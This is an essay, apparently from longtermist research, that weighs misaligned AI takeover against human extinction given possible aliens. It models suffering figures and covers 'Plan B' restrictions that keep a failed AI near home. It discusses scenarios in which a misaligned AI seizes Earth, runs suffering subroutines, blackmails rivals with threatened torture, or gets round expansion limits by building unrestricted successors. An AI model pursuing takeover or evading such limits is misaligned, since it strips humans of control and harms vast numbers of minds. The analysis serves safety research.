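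Suffering on planets that aliens had seeded belongs in *a*, since it results from their use of space. This suffering gives the AI an advantage over those aliens. But seeded planets face the same limit as natural ones, because their animals live on the small fraction of starlight that reaches the ground.

### An AI that keeps or copies the animals

The AI might not get rid of the animals either. A misaligned AI with some leftover interest in nature might preserve every biosphere it found, or put Earth's animals on many other planets. An AI with no interest in animals might still simulate them. Tomasik suggests that a superintelligence could run vast numbers of simulations of evolution on different types of planet to work out what kinds of aliens it might meet. If it needed accurate results, it might have to simulate the animals in enough detail that they could feel pain.

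An AI could power simulated animals with a star's full output, rather than just the sunlight that falls on a planet. If simulated animals needed as much energy as real ones, a single star could support as many of them as two billion living planets. An AI that dismantled every biosphere in a small galaxy could then recreate all of their suffering by using one star to simulate the animals for study. Simulated animals might need far less energy than real ones, in which case a fraction of a star would be enough.

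Other civilizations could do the same for their own reasons. Tomasik's later essay suggests that people might build virtual wildernesses to explore, create fantasy creatures for games, or simulate ecosystems to learn about evolution. Some environmentalists might want a simulated wilderness that nobody ever visited. So aliens who left real animals alone could still multiply animal suffering through simulations, and a comparison between them and the AI has to consider what each would want to simulate. An AI that wanted only paperclips wouldn't value wilderness, but it would have at least as much reason as anyone to run simulations to predict its rivals.

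### Killing animals and preventing their existence

Many people who would accept that it is better to prevent some biospheres would still object to an AI killing the animals already living in one. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* discusses a similar problem for opponents of panspermia. If wild animals' lives are so bad that people shouldn't create more of them, it seems to follow that people should kill the ones on Earth. The manuscript calls this the *logger argument*, after a phrase that Tyler John and Jeff Sebo use for the idea that destroying animals' habitats is good for the animals.

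The manuscript replies that someone can consistently condemn people for conceiving a child they intend to abandon and still not want to kill orphans. Nearly all animals try to avoid death, which may be a reason not to kill them even if it would have been better not to create them. John and Sebo add that exterminating animals would badly influence the beliefs and values of the people who did it.

This reply defends opponents of panspermia but weakens the case for the AI. It gives no reason to object when the AI takes apart a planet of microbes, which prevents animals from existing, but it implies that freezing a planet of living animals is wrong. O'Brien's other argument against panspermia doesn't help the AI either. He argues that anyone who creates sentient beings has duties to them that a panspermia mission can't fulfil. That is a reason not to seed a planet, but nobody created the animals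 on a planet where life began by itself, so leaving them alone doesn't violate a creator's duties.

Someone who only adds up suffering won't be satisfied with this distinction. If a planet's animals live for about a year each and would otherwise continue for a billion years, the animals alive when the AI arrives are about a billionth of all those whose lives it ends or prevents. Their deaths barely affect the total, especially since most of them would have died painfully anyway. The question is whether killing is the sort of wrong that a large enough benefit to the total can justify. (Whether anyone loses by never existing is the non-identity problem again.)

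If the universe improves when an AI sterilizes a planet full of suffering animals, then it seems people ought to sterilize such planets on purpose, starting with Earth. Most people would see this as a good reason to think that at least one premise is false, or that the total amount of suffering isn't all that matters. A strict suffering-focused view does imply that an Earth without sentient life would contain less suffering, which the view holds matters most. Its defenders can't avoid that implication by pointing out that it sounds unpleasant. But they can deny that it would be right to bring about such an Earth, and they can argue that trying to would make things worse in practice.

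### Why suffering-focused writers don't recommend acting on it

Helping animals would usually be better than killing them, and only a technologically advanced civilization could help them. Pearce points out that only humans or their successors are capable of phasing out the cruelties of the rest of the living world, and he thinks it is unfruitful to contemplate destroying human civilization. Those successors might eventually be responsible for a region as large as the observable universe. It would make little sense to give up the chance to help animals on that scale for an AI that might remove some of them by accident.

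Uncertainty is another reason for restraint. Soryl and Sandberg base their moratorium partly on the concern that directed panspermia may be impossible to undo once it has begun. Sterilization is just as final, whereas people who leave a planet alone can still seed it later if it is dead, or help its animals if it is living. A misaligned AI in permanent control would remove both choices, whatever people later learned about what the animals feel.

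Tomasik thinks it about 70% likely that space colonization by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it reduced, leaving aside any deals between people with different values. But he doesn't recommend trying to stop it, mainly because he favors cooperation. Somebody will probably develop the technology anyway, and the people who do will hold most of the power. He would rather offer them a compromise in which those who worry about suffering accept expansion and the others agree to take more precautions against suffering. Suppose a campaign to prevent expansion has a 1% chance of success, while bargaining has a 50% chance of eliminating a fifth of the suffering. Bargaining then removes ten times as much suffering on average. It would also do some good if expansion turned out to reduce suffering, which Tomasik thinks is about 30% likely.

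Tomasik compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, the most successful strategies retaliated but never betrayed the other player first. People who want to reduce suffering depend on their reputation too. Most people already care about suffering, and Tomasik fears that extreme tactics would make "suffering reducer" a term of abuse and lead others to dismiss the cause. Helping a dangerous AI escape, in the hope that it would clear some distant planets of animals, would damage that reputation more than almost any other tactic he could have had in mind.

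A deal could also prevent far more suffering than the AI would by destroying biospheres. The concessions Tomasik would ask for include that the people who settle space don't spread wildlife or run simulations full of suffering. Since one star could power as much simulated wildlife as two billion planets could support, an agreement not to use a single star this way might prevent more suffering than sterilizing a small galaxy.

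## When displacing a spacefaring civilization would reduce suffering

A civilization that used most of a star's light could cause far more suffering than the animals on any planet orbiting that star would experience. For someone who wants less suffering, the choice between takeover and extinction therefore depends mostly on the minds that aliens or a misaligned AI would create.

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) uses the term *suffering risks* for outcomes with severe suffering on an astronomical scale, and argues that superintelligent AI could cause or prevent them. Such outcomes can happen even if nearly everyone is happy. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* gives the example of a future with 10^35 happy beings and 10^25 unhappy ones, which is one unhappy being for every 10 billion happy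 ones. On a strict suffering-focused view, *a* would be negative if aliens created such a future.

### The condition when both do harm

If the AI's use of space does harm and the aliens' use does good, takeover is worse than extinction. If the AI's does good and the aliens' does harm, takeover is better. When both do harm, takeover is still worth *m* and extinction *s·a*, so takeover is less bad if

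|*m*| < *s*·|*a*|,

where the bars mean the size of a number without its minus sign.

Displacing the aliens would reduce suffering only if they are worse than the AI by some margin, because they would leave part of the space empty and empty space contains no suffering. If they would settle 64% of the space, their use of it must be more than 1/0.64, or 1.56, times as bad as the AI's per unit of space. Finnveden gives about 1.4, which matches aliens settling 70% of the space rather than 64%.

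The margin grows if some aliens lose control to AIs of their own. The last column of the table shows the case where a third of them do, and those AIs cause as much suffering per unit of space as one from Earth. The aliens who keep control then have to cause even more suffering for displacement to reduce the total.

| Recovered share (*s*) | How many times as bad as the AI aliens must be on average | How many times as bad aliens in control must be if a third lose control |
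|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 14.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.64 | 1.56 | 1.84 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.17 |

### Where the suffering would come from

Most of the suffering in a spacefaring civilization would probably be in digital minds, which run on computers instead of brains. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) think some of these minds might be sentient. An expanding civilization or AI could use enormous numbers of them in its mines, factories and laboratories. It could also run *suffering subroutines*, parts of larger programs that resemble the pain processes in animal brains closely enough to suffer.

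*Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) argues that an AI with no preference against suffering would create suffering minds for the slightest benefit to its goals, even if it had no desire to cause suffering. If a design that felt pain worked 0.1% better than one that didn't, the AI would use it everywhere, and so would aliens who didn't care about suffering. Evolution has produced many sentient minds, which weakly suggests that some of the easiest ways to build a mind include the capacity to suffer.

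In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik suggests that robots which avoid danger roughly as animals do might feel something like stress or fear. Even with their physical pain turned off, they might be distressed when they failed at a task. But mass production might need few such minds. Once a paperclip factory works, simple machines can repeat the same steps with no hunger, no predators and few accidents. Tomasik quotes Schneider, who says that people are most conscious of what they are doing when learning something new, and that an experienced driver on a familiar road can rely on unconscious processing. A superintelligence that was expert at everything might rarely need consciousness. This argument is less reassuring if the AI's goal requires endless varied computation, or if the aliens want an interesting civilization.

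Scientific simulations could be worse than factories. An AI might experiment on simulated minds without giving them a digital equivalent of anaesthetic, or prepare for war by simulating huge numbers of possible battles in detail. Simulating a planet down to its basic physics would probably require a computer larger than the planet, so most simulations would have to be much coarser. Nobody knows how coarse a simulated mind can be and still suffer. Aliens might also run simulations for fun, such as violent games in which the monsters are conscious.

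Only a being that cares what others feel can be cruel. Tomasik notes in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, that for thousands of years many religious people have believed that a perfectly good god would punish most of humanity forever. Aliens who held similar beliefs and controlled a few galaxies could carry out the punishment themselves. Deliberate suffering could also be far more intense for the resources it uses, because a mind made to suffer can be built solely for that purpose, while a worker's mind has to do its job. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think a mind made to suffer might produce experience orders of magnitude more efficiently.

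Aliens who are neither cruel nor careless with their technology could still cause a great deal of suffering. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that aligning AI with a society's current values could make that society's moral blind spots permanent. Aliens in full control of their AI might treat digital workers the way people treat chickens on factory farms.

An AI could also do terrible things because its makers nearly succeeded in aligning it. The essay on Reducing Suffering calls this a *near miss*. In its simplest example, a cosmic ray reverses the sign of the AI's goal, and the AI tries to minimize everything people value. A human error could have the same effect. When an aide asked about a suspicious email to John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, a technical staffer replied that it was "legitimate" when he had meant to type "illegitimate". Hackers then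 got into the account. In a milder near miss, people ask for as many happy minds as possible and get minds with severe depression.

An AI that wanted only paperclips would make neither mistake. Even so, Tomasik has no firm opinion about whether near misses cause more suffering overall. An AI that had absorbed most human values might avoid causing the worst kinds of agony, while a paperclip maker would cause them whenever that helped it make paperclips.

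### Three cases

Let 1 be the amount of suffering if all the energy in the whole space went to workers whose pain was only a side effect. For the same energy, minds made to suffer will count as 1,000 times worse, which is an invented number. Aliens would settle 64% of the space.

In the first case, an indifferent AI displaces caring aliens. The AI spends 1% of its energy on sentient workers, so takeover causes 0.01 units of suffering. The aliens want a rich and varied civilization and spend 5% of their energy on sentient minds, but they prevent 95% of the suffering those minds would otherwise have. They would therefore cause 0.0025 units if they settled everything, or 0.0016 if they settled only their share. Using the second figure, takeover is about six times as bad as extinction.

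With these numbers, even well-intentioned aliens would have to prevent at least 69% of the suffering for extinction to be less bad than takeover. If they prevented only half, the suffering from extinction would be 0.016, more than from takeover. If the AI's workers felt nothing, a strict suffering-focused view would favour takeover over even the most careful aliens. A milder view that gave some weight to the aliens' happiness could easily favour the aliens.

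Now suppose that the same AI displaces cruel aliens, who use a tenth of a percent of their energy on minds made to suffer. If those minds suffer 1,000 times as intensely as ordinary workers, this causes as much suffering as using all of the energy on ordinary workers would. The aliens' share of the space is 0.64, and takeover is 64 times less bad. Even if the aliens were kind to one another and used almost none of their energy on cruelty, cruelty would still account for nearly all the suffering.

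If the AI instead ran vast numbers of sentient subprocesses, it could cause more suffering than even the cruel aliens, without being cruel itself. An AI that spent 80% of its energy on these subprocesses would cause 0.8 units of suffering, compared with 0.64 for the cruel aliens and 0.0016 for the caring ones. Whether this is likely depends on how much of the AI's work needs minds that can suffer, rather than on how hostile it is.

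| Case | Suffering after takeover | Suffering after extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent AI, caring aliens | 0.01 | 0.0016 |
| Indifferent AI, cruel aliens | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| AI with vast numbers of sentient subprocesses, cruel aliens | 0.8 | 0.64 |

Small chances of extreme outcomes could outweigh all of this. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the AI's goal had been reversed and it used all its energy to cause agony would raise the expected suffering from takeover by 1, which is more than the cruel aliens cause. If alien civilizations ran the same risk with their own AIs, the expected suffering after extinction would rise by 0.64, and the indifferent AI would again be worse than the caring aliens but less bad than the cruel ones.

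### Rough estimates of who would cause more

In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Riché lists several arguments about whether humans or aliens would cause more suffering, but endorses none of them and found no work that studies the comparison in depth. The existing answers are a handful of guesses, most of which compare aliens or AI with humans rather than aliens with AI.

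Tomasik thinks humans are probably more compassionate than the average civilization. People seem much more empathetic than most animals, perhaps because of parental care and trade, though any species that develops advanced technology may have had some of the same advantages. He admits that people tend to agree with the morals they grew up with. He also thinks human expansion could be worse because people would tend to create minds like their own, which are more likely to suffer in ways we recognize.

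In Tomasik's example, humans would cause 0.5 units of suffering and aliens would cause 1. Expansion from Earth is then less bad than leaving space alone if the chance that aliens would come instead is above 50%. If there is a 50% chance that compassionate people lose control to something as bad as the aliens, the chance that aliens would come has to be above 75%. In his Reducing Suffering essay on the Fermi paradox, Tomasik puts this chance at no more than about 70%, so on these numbers it would be better if nothing left Earth.

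In a refined version of the example, the aliens also lose control to an AI half the time, and such an AI may be better or worse than the aliens. If takeover on Earth is certain and aliens have a 70% chance of coming, takeover is less bad than extinction only if an AI causes less than about 54% as much suffering as aliens who keep control.

Tomasik also compares a typical rogue AI with a "human-inspired" one that carries out human values. He made up the numbers below, in arbitrary units, and warns that they have huge error bars.

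| Source of suffering | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | – |
| Simulations people value for their own sake | – | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | – | −15 |
| Preserving or simulating nature | – | −3 |
| Making the universe larger or longer-lasting | −100 | −70 |
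| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | – | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228 |

The rogue AI does slightly better overall because the human-inspired AI deliberately creates many more minds. If aliens resembled the human-inspired AI, they would be only 1.09 times as bad as the rogue AI, well below the 1.56 needed for takeover to be less bad than extinction. Without the last two sources, which depend on discoveries nobody can foresee, the totals are −110 for the rogue AI and −208 for the human-inspired AI. The aliens would then be 1.9 times as bad, and takeover would be less bad than extinction. The answer therefore depends on two guesses about whether anyone can enlarge the universe and one about unknown ways to help.

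The AI's goal also matters. An AI that wanted to minimize something, such as cancer, would prefer a smaller universe. For such an AI, Tomasik suggests changing the −100 in its total to +50, which brings the total to −60. He guesses that these AIs are less common than those that want more of something.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that even people who expect human expansion to do harm should expect alien expansion to be worse, because what people would value on reflection probably depends partly on human culture and brains. Several early readers didn't expect their own values to depend on such things. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, an alien future has a worse ratio of good to harm than a human one, but may contain less of both.

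Suppose a human future contains 4 units of good and 6 of harm, for a total of −2. Aliens produce half as much good and harm combined, and their ratio of good to harm is half as high. That gives 1.25 units of good and 3.75 of harm, for a total of −2.5. If the chance of non-human expansion after human extinction is 30%, extinction is worth −0.75. Human expansion is still the worse outcome, but by 1.25 instead of the 2 it would be if no one else expanded. Accounting for aliens therefore makes human expansion look less bad to a pessimist, without necessarily making it look good.

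They conclude that nearly every moral view would prefer expansion guided by human values to expansion by an AI with arbitrary values. Their closest comparison between such an AI and aliens is in a footnote, where they suggest that humans might be worse at coordination than, say, intelligent ants, and so more likely to release an uncontrolled AI that was worse than an ant civilization. They think judgements like this are too specific to be reliable.

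Anthony DiGiovanni's 2021 critique of their article applies the condition above to humans and aliens. If human expansion does harm, it is better than extinction only if non-human expansion would be more than 1/*p* times as bad, where *p* is the chance that non-human expansion would happen. If *p* is 30%, it would have to be more than about 3.3 times as bad. DiGiovanni doesn't think the evidence supports such a large difference. People have extended moral concern to strangers and some animals, but they have also built factory farms, committed genocides and shown more planned aggression than other primates.

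DiGiovanni is also less optimistic about future altruism. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's estimate of cosmic rescue uses a 40-to-1 ratio of good to bad spending, but DiGiovanni would accept 10 to 1 at most. About 4.5% of resources would then reduce existing harm and 10% would create new harm, which reverses Brauner and Grosse-Holz's conclusion.

DiGiovanni guesses, very tentatively, that a misaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans, and finds it plausible that evolved aliens would care about spreading sentient life about as much as humans do. If both are right, the AI would cause slightly less suffering in a given galaxy than the aliens would, but the difference is too small to make takeover better than extinction. If aliens are as bad as humans and the AI is 90% as bad, takeover causes 0.9 times as much suffering as humans would, and extinction causes 0.64 times as much.

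These comparisons may also matter to people without a suffering-focused view. DiGiovanni argues that if a good future has to meet many conditions, while pain alone is enough to make a future bad, most civilizations with unfamiliar goals will produce little value and possibly a lot of harm. Both *a* and *m* could then be negative even for someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally.

### More borders

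An AI from Earth would also bring another power into the region. Finnveden estimates that its arrival would make 1.7% of the reachable region newly contested, about 36% as much space as the AI would reach first. If conflict caused *w* units of suffering per unit of contested space, the harm from takeover would be |*m*| + 0.36*w*.

If aliens are set at 1 and the AI at 0.5, takeover without conflict causes 0.14 less suffering than extinction. Conflict would cancel this advantage if *w* were above 0.39. Nobody has a good estimate of *w*, and it could be close to zero if the two sides stopped at the border.

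Suffering could also be very high if one side made threats. An AI that wanted ten more galaxies might tell caring aliens that it would torture a trillion minds unless they handed the galaxies over. The threat would have no effect on aliens who didn't care. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect this kind of blackmail to use few resources, because uncooperative acts leave everyone worse off. But on the scale used in the three cases, using 0.01% of the region's energy to carry out threats would cause 0.1 units of suffering, ten times the figure for the indifferent AI's workers. One commenter on DiGiovanni's critique suggested that a universe of aliens who cared only about spreading life might be better than one full of compassionate humans, because the humans' AIs could end up doing the opposite of what the humans wanted in an escalating conflict.

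Trade might prevent this because fighting is wasteful. Suppose two powers are equally likely to win a war over 100 galaxies, and the war would destroy 40 of them. Each would get an average of 30 galaxies by fighting, but 50 by splitting them evenly. Tomasik expects any two civilizations to gain from trade if each additional unit of control is worth less to them than the one before. Even an AI that valued every additional paperclip equally would prefer 50 galaxies to an average of 30.

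Caring aliens could also offer the AI a trade for using workers that feel no pain, much like the anaesthetic deal Finnveden suggests. In the case where the AI runs vast numbers of sentient subprocesses, a deal that removed 99% of their suffering would lower the total from 0.8 to 0.008. Cruel aliens wouldn't offer such a deal, so the AI's treatment of its workers might depend on which aliens it met.

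Bargains can fail even when both sides would gain. Each may overestimate its chance of winning a war, or be unable to prove that it will keep its word. DiGiovanni points out that game theory gives several reasons why rational agents can miss enormous gains from trade. People disagree about how common war in space would be. Torres expects civilizations to attack before their neighbours can, and has made a similar case about human colonies. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* calls that picture of human colonies largely flawed, but agrees that any strategy for space should take suffering risks seriously.

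Competition with aliens could change the AI's goals before any fighting started. Tomasik credits Caspar Oesterheld with the idea that an AI that had taken over Earth might still be under pressure from alien rivals to build more powerful successors quickly, before it could check that they shared its goals. The successor that eventually met the aliens might cause much more or much less suffering than the AI that first took over.

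## What the comparison implies for choosing which risks to reduce

A charity that can fund only one project might have to choose between preparing for an engineered pandemic and paying researchers to work on AI alignment. Human extinction and AI takeover would both end the human future, but they would leave different amounts of space to aliens, so the choice depends partly on what aliens would do with that space. In 2025 Riché built a simple model for people making such choices.

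The model starts from the *existence neutrality hypothesis*, which combines the Civ-Saturation and Civ-Similarity hypotheses. If aliens would take most of the space anyway and use it about as well as we would, it makes little difference whether a civilization from Earth ever expands. Riché measures how close the hypothesis is to the truth by dividing the value of the space if humanity never expands by its value if humanity does. The ratio is 0 if everything of value is lost without us and 1 if our absence makes no difference. Riché multiplies the estimate that aliens would recover 84% of the resources by a cautious 90% for how well they would use them, and gets about 0.75.

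Because Civ-Similarity compares aliens with whatever humanity is likely to produce, a ratio of 0.75 doesn't mean aliens would achieve 75% of what an aligned human civilization would.

### Four aims and what they gain

The model has three outcomes. An aligned civilization from Earth expands, which is worth 1. A misaligned AI expands, which is worth 0. Or nothing from Earth expands, which is worth *s·a*, as before. If *p* is the probability that something from Earth expands and *g* is the probability that it is aligned if it does, the expected value is

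*p·g* + (1 − *p*)·*s·a*.

Under Riché's ratio, *s·a* equals 0.75 times the initial value of *g* and stays fixed while people try to change *p* and *g*.

Each aim moves probability from one outcome to another, and its value per unit of probability moved is the difference between the values of the two outcomes. Making expansion aligned replaces an outcome worth 0 with one worth 1, so it gains 1. Making a misaligned AI less likely to expand replaces 0 with *s·a*. Surviving to expand, for example by preventing a deadly pandemic, replaces *s·a* with *g*, the value of an average expansion from Earth. Surviving and being aligned splits the effort equally between survival and alignment, so its value is the average of the values of those two aims.

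Riché works through two scenarios. In both, an aligned civilization always expands and a misaligned AI has a 50% chance of doing so, since it might destroy humanity and then fail to survive, or have no interest in space. If the chance of alignment is 50%, an aligned civilization expands in 50 of 100 possible futures, a misaligned AI expands in 25, and nothing expands in 25. So *g* is 50/75, or 0.67, and *s·a* is 0.5. If the chance of alignment is 1%, *g* is about 0.02 and *s·a* is about 0.015.

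| Aim | Gain per unit of probability | 50% chance of alignment | 1% chance of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving to expand | *g* − *s·a* | 0.17 | 0.005 |
| Making expansion aligned | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both together | (1 + *g* − *s·a*)/2 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Making a misaligned AI less likely to expand | *s·a* | 0.5 | 0.015 |

If aliens would do nothing with the space, surviving would be worth 0.67 in the first scenario and limiting the AI's expansion would be worth nothing. With Riché's ratio, limiting the AI's expansion would be worth three times as much as surviving.

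These gains are per percentage point, not per dollar. Raising a probability from 1% to 2% doubles it and may be much harder than raising it from 50% to 51%. Riché also gives a version that accounts for this difference in difficulty, but the results above are easier to compare with the rest of the argument.

### If aliens don't share our fate

The 0.015 is odd because people who expect humanity to lose control of AI have the most reason to prepare for it, yet by these numbers preparing is almost worthless to them.

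This happens because *s·a* is fixed at 75% of *g*, so lowering humanity's chance of success lowers the value of the aliens' galaxies by the same factor. In the 1% scenario, keeping a misaligned AI at home leaves the space to civilizations that are nearly as certain to fail as we are.

Now suppose the aliens' chances are independent of ours. Suppose also that they would recover 84% of the space, that two thirds of them keep control of their AI, as in Soares's wild guess, and that those that do are as good as an aligned human civilization. Then *s·a* is 0.84 × 2/3, or 0.56, in both scenarios.

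| Aim, with independent aliens | 50% chance of alignment | 1% chance of alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving to expand | 0.11 | −0.54 |
| Making expansion aligned | 1 | 1 |
| Both together | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| Making a misaligned AI less likely to expand | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Limiting a failed AI's expansion is now worth more than half as much as alignment, even to someone who thinks alignment is almost hopeless. In the 1% scenario, humanity's survival becomes harmful because nearly any expansion into space that humanity might start would be by a misaligned AI. This doesn't justify letting a pandemic happen, because the calculation leaves out the billions of people who would die and assumes the survivors could never raise the 2% chance that an expansion is aligned.

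Anyone who uses Riché's fixed ratio has to defend the claim that whatever makes alignment hopeless for us makes it hopeless for nearly everyone. Some correlation is likely, but this claim requires a very strong one. In the earlier example of correlated failures, aliens still had an 18% chance of success after Earth failed, which makes *s·a* about 0.15. That is ten times its value in the 1% scenario and about a quarter of its value for independent aliens.

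Someone who uses 0.56 for *s·a* has to defend three claims: that a failure on Earth is weak evidence about aliens, that aliens would recover most of the space, and that successful aliens are as good as successful humans. The value falls to 0.07 if aliens would recover only 10% of the space, or to 0.17 if successful aliens are only 0.3 times as good as successful humans.

The claim that aliens are as good as us requires an unusual kind of impartiality. In *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI*, a reader asked whether alignment would then have to mean something other than following human values. The reply was that an impartial person who values something only because humans value it should also value what aliens value. Many people would reject this, and they should use a lower number for the value of aliens relative to humans.

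### Keeping a failed AI near home

Riché calls work on the last aim "Plan B". The main suggestion is to train early AI systems to prefer not to settle space. If people later build an AI that lets them correct it, they can remove this preference. If an AI seizes power first, the preference might survive and keep that AI near the sun.

A takeover would be evidence that people had little control over the AI's values. That is a problem for Plan B too, because it works only if training fails to make an AI care about people but succeeds in making it stay near its home star. This could happen, since staying near one star is a much simpler goal than looking after human welfare. But expansion helps with so many other goals that an AI would always have a reason to find a way around the restriction, perhaps by building a successor without it.

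The AI's exact preference also matters. An AI that wanted nobody to settle space might travel to other galaxies to stop aliens from settling them, which would displace the aliens and put nothing in their place. A goal that doesn't concern space at all would be safer. An AI that cared only about what happened on Earth over the next thousand years would have little use for a galaxy it couldn't reach for millions of years. It would also have less to gain from a takeover, so limiting an AI's goals in this way might prevent some takeovers as well as reduce the damage from others.

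Safeguards that don't depend on the AI's goals look less promising. People could keep the machinery for building and launching probes out of its control, but an AI that ruled Earth could eventually build its own. Even a million-year delay would put few galaxies beyond its reach, so a safeguard that held for a century would protect almost none.

A restriction could also outlast its purpose and stop an aligned civilization from expanding. In Riché's 50% scenario, this would lose half the value of an aligned expansion, and aligned expansions are twice as common as misaligned ones. To be worth having, the restriction therefore has to be more than twice as likely to stop a misaligned AI as to stop an aligned civilization. In the 1% scenario with independent aliens, it would be worth having even if it were 60 times as likely to stop an aligned civilization as a misaligned AI, because aligned civilizations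 are so rare.

People who don't think value grows in proportion to the space a society occupies would worry less about this mistake. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), MacAskill described a flourishing society that never leaves the solar system and ends with the sun in about five billion years. Because there are some 10^22 stars within reach, the total view implies that such a society could achieve less than one part in 10^22 of what is possible. MacAskill found that hard to believe. If such a society is already close to the best possible, it loses little by staying in its solar system. But then aliens also lose less when an AI takes their outlying galaxies, provided it leaves them their home.

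Riché warns that some safety work could make misaligned expansion more likely. The first AIs able to destroy humanity may be too weak to survive without it, so if they destroyed it, they would leave space open to aliens. Preventing those disasters without making progress on alignment could give people time to build a stronger AI that does expand. Riché thinks this is unlikely to make such work harmful overall, and the same work might also give people more time to solve alignment or get early AIs to help with it.

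### Warning the aliens

In *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create*, James Miller and Alexey Turchin propose using existing transmitters to send a radio warning.

A misaligned AI could reach aliens at the speed of light, faster than any probe, by transmitting its design. Turchin, in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, describes a transmission that contains the design for a self-copying AI. Aliens who built it would lose control to it. A warning would tell them not to run or build anything described in a message from Earth until they had somehow checked who sent it. If they complied, the AI would have to send ships, which at 90% of the speed of light would reach the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, about 280,000 years after the warning.

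Miller and Turchin also want to influence the AI. Their message would ask aliens to treat an AI better if it had treated its makers well. An AI that learned about the broadcast from its training data couldn't rule out that aliens had heard it, so it might decide to keep humans alive. One defender compared this to shouting out of a window that an intruder is about to kill you, when neither you nor the intruder knows whether there are police outside.

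The warning would probably reach few species that could still use it. Humanity may have only a couple of centuries between inventing radio and either building superintelligence or destroying itself. If other species are similar, most of those that can hear the warning will already have faced the problem. Miller replies that the possible benefit is enormous and a broadcast costs very little.

Distance is also a serious obstacle. *Earth Detecting Earth* (2025) calculates how far away our present-day instruments could detect various signs of human technology. Radar beams aimed at the sky can be detected farthest away, about a thousand times as far as the strongest sign that doesn't use radio. An aimed beam is therefore the right choice, but Andromeda is 50,000 times as far away as a star 50 light-years from here. If a 100-metre dish could just pick up the message at that star, a dish in Andromeda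 would have to be 5,000 kilometres wide. Turchin answers that advanced civilizations would have bigger receivers, but a civilization able to build one that size is among the least likely to need advice about AI.

Some critics fear that a broadcast would attract hostile aliens. Miller and Turchin reply that Earth's atmosphere has shown signs of life for hundreds of millions of years, so any aliens able to harm us probably already know there is life here. They accept that if people do align their AI, aliens who heard the warning may distrust everything Earth sends afterwards.

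Encouraging an early AI to think about aliens may also be unwise. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* points out that no known task requires an AI to do this, and suggests designing the first advanced AI not to. One danger is that the AI might model an alien civilization in enough detail to create minds that matter morally.

No agreed rule clearly forbids the broadcast. The International Academy of Astronautics' *Draft Declaration of Principles Concerning Sending Communications with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1995) proposed that no state should send a message before international consultations. Under the academy's *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), researchers should not reply to a confirmed signal before such consultations, but a footnote excludes messages sent before anyone has detected aliens.

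The best justification for the broadcast is its effect on the AI, and even that is doubtful. A superintelligence could work out how weak the signal was and how few aliens could have understood it, probably better than the senders could.

### Whether preventing extinction matters less

Riché concludes that preventing extinction has 75% less long-term value than people usually assume. This conclusion could shift a lot of funding. By Riché's count, the funder Open Philanthropy spent 4% of its 2024 grant money on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, about 22% as much as it spent on risks from advanced AI.

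The 75% reduction follows directly from Riché's ratio, and milder assumptions give a much smaller one. In the 50% scenario, surviving is worth 0.67 if aliens would do nothing with the space and 0.17 with Riché's ratio. If aliens would recover 10% of the space and two thirds of them succeed as well as humans would, it is worth 0.60. If they would recover 84% but the successful ones are only 0.3 times as good as humans, it is worth 0.50. The large reduction requires aliens to be both common and good. Riché accepts that the reduction doesn't apply to people who use causal decision theory, for whom extinction leaves roughly nothing.

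MacAskill has long seen aliens as a reason to favour improving the future over preventing extinction, but he suggested in Tremlett's symposium that aliens reduce the value of preventing extinction by a factor of ten at most. Riché agreed, unless the universe is more crowded than expected or another intelligent species would soon evolve on Earth. A project that became ten times less valuable could still be the best available if it were cheap enough. But the factor-of-ten limit holds only if aliens' prospects are no better than ours, and the −0.54 above is an example of what can happen if their prospects are much better.

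The philosopher Tyler John objected that people can steer the human future but not an alien one. The expected value of surviving already includes the effect of that steering. John expects a spacefaring civilization from Earth to achieve about 0.0001% of all possible value, so a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of using 1% of the universe as well as possible would be worth 100 times as much as avoiding extinction. John and Riché disagree about aliens, but both prioritize improving the future over avoiding extinction.

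MacAskill's objection is more damaging to the idea that aliens are about as good as us. If people working together could make Earth's civilization much better or much worse, it is arbitrary to give aliens the value we expect for ourselves today. We should compare our prospects with those of a civilization picked at random, and ours could be quite a bit better. Riché replied that this matters little while our actions change the expected value by less than 1%, though it could matter a great deal to whoever chooses the values of the first superintelligence. That reply is reasonable for a single donor, but a government deciding how the whole world develops AI can't rely on it.

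The size of the problem also depends on how likely extinction is. One participant in the symposium put the chance that intelligent life from Earth dies out this century at much less than 1%, because an AI that survived humanity would count as intelligent life. MacAskill guessed 1% to 5% for reaching a point of no return, after which Earth never produces another technological species. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, put the risk at about 90% without a global moratorium, but that figure includes takeover by an AI that doesn't matter morally. In the terms used here, most of that 90% is takeover risk, so the arguments for preventing takeover apply to it.

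Preventing extinction also has strong justifications that don't depend on what lives in other galaxies. US agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million. MacAskill calculated that, at this rate, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. Others doubted that a figure meant for small trade-offs applies at that scale. Even a much lower figure would justify spending a lot on preventing pandemics.

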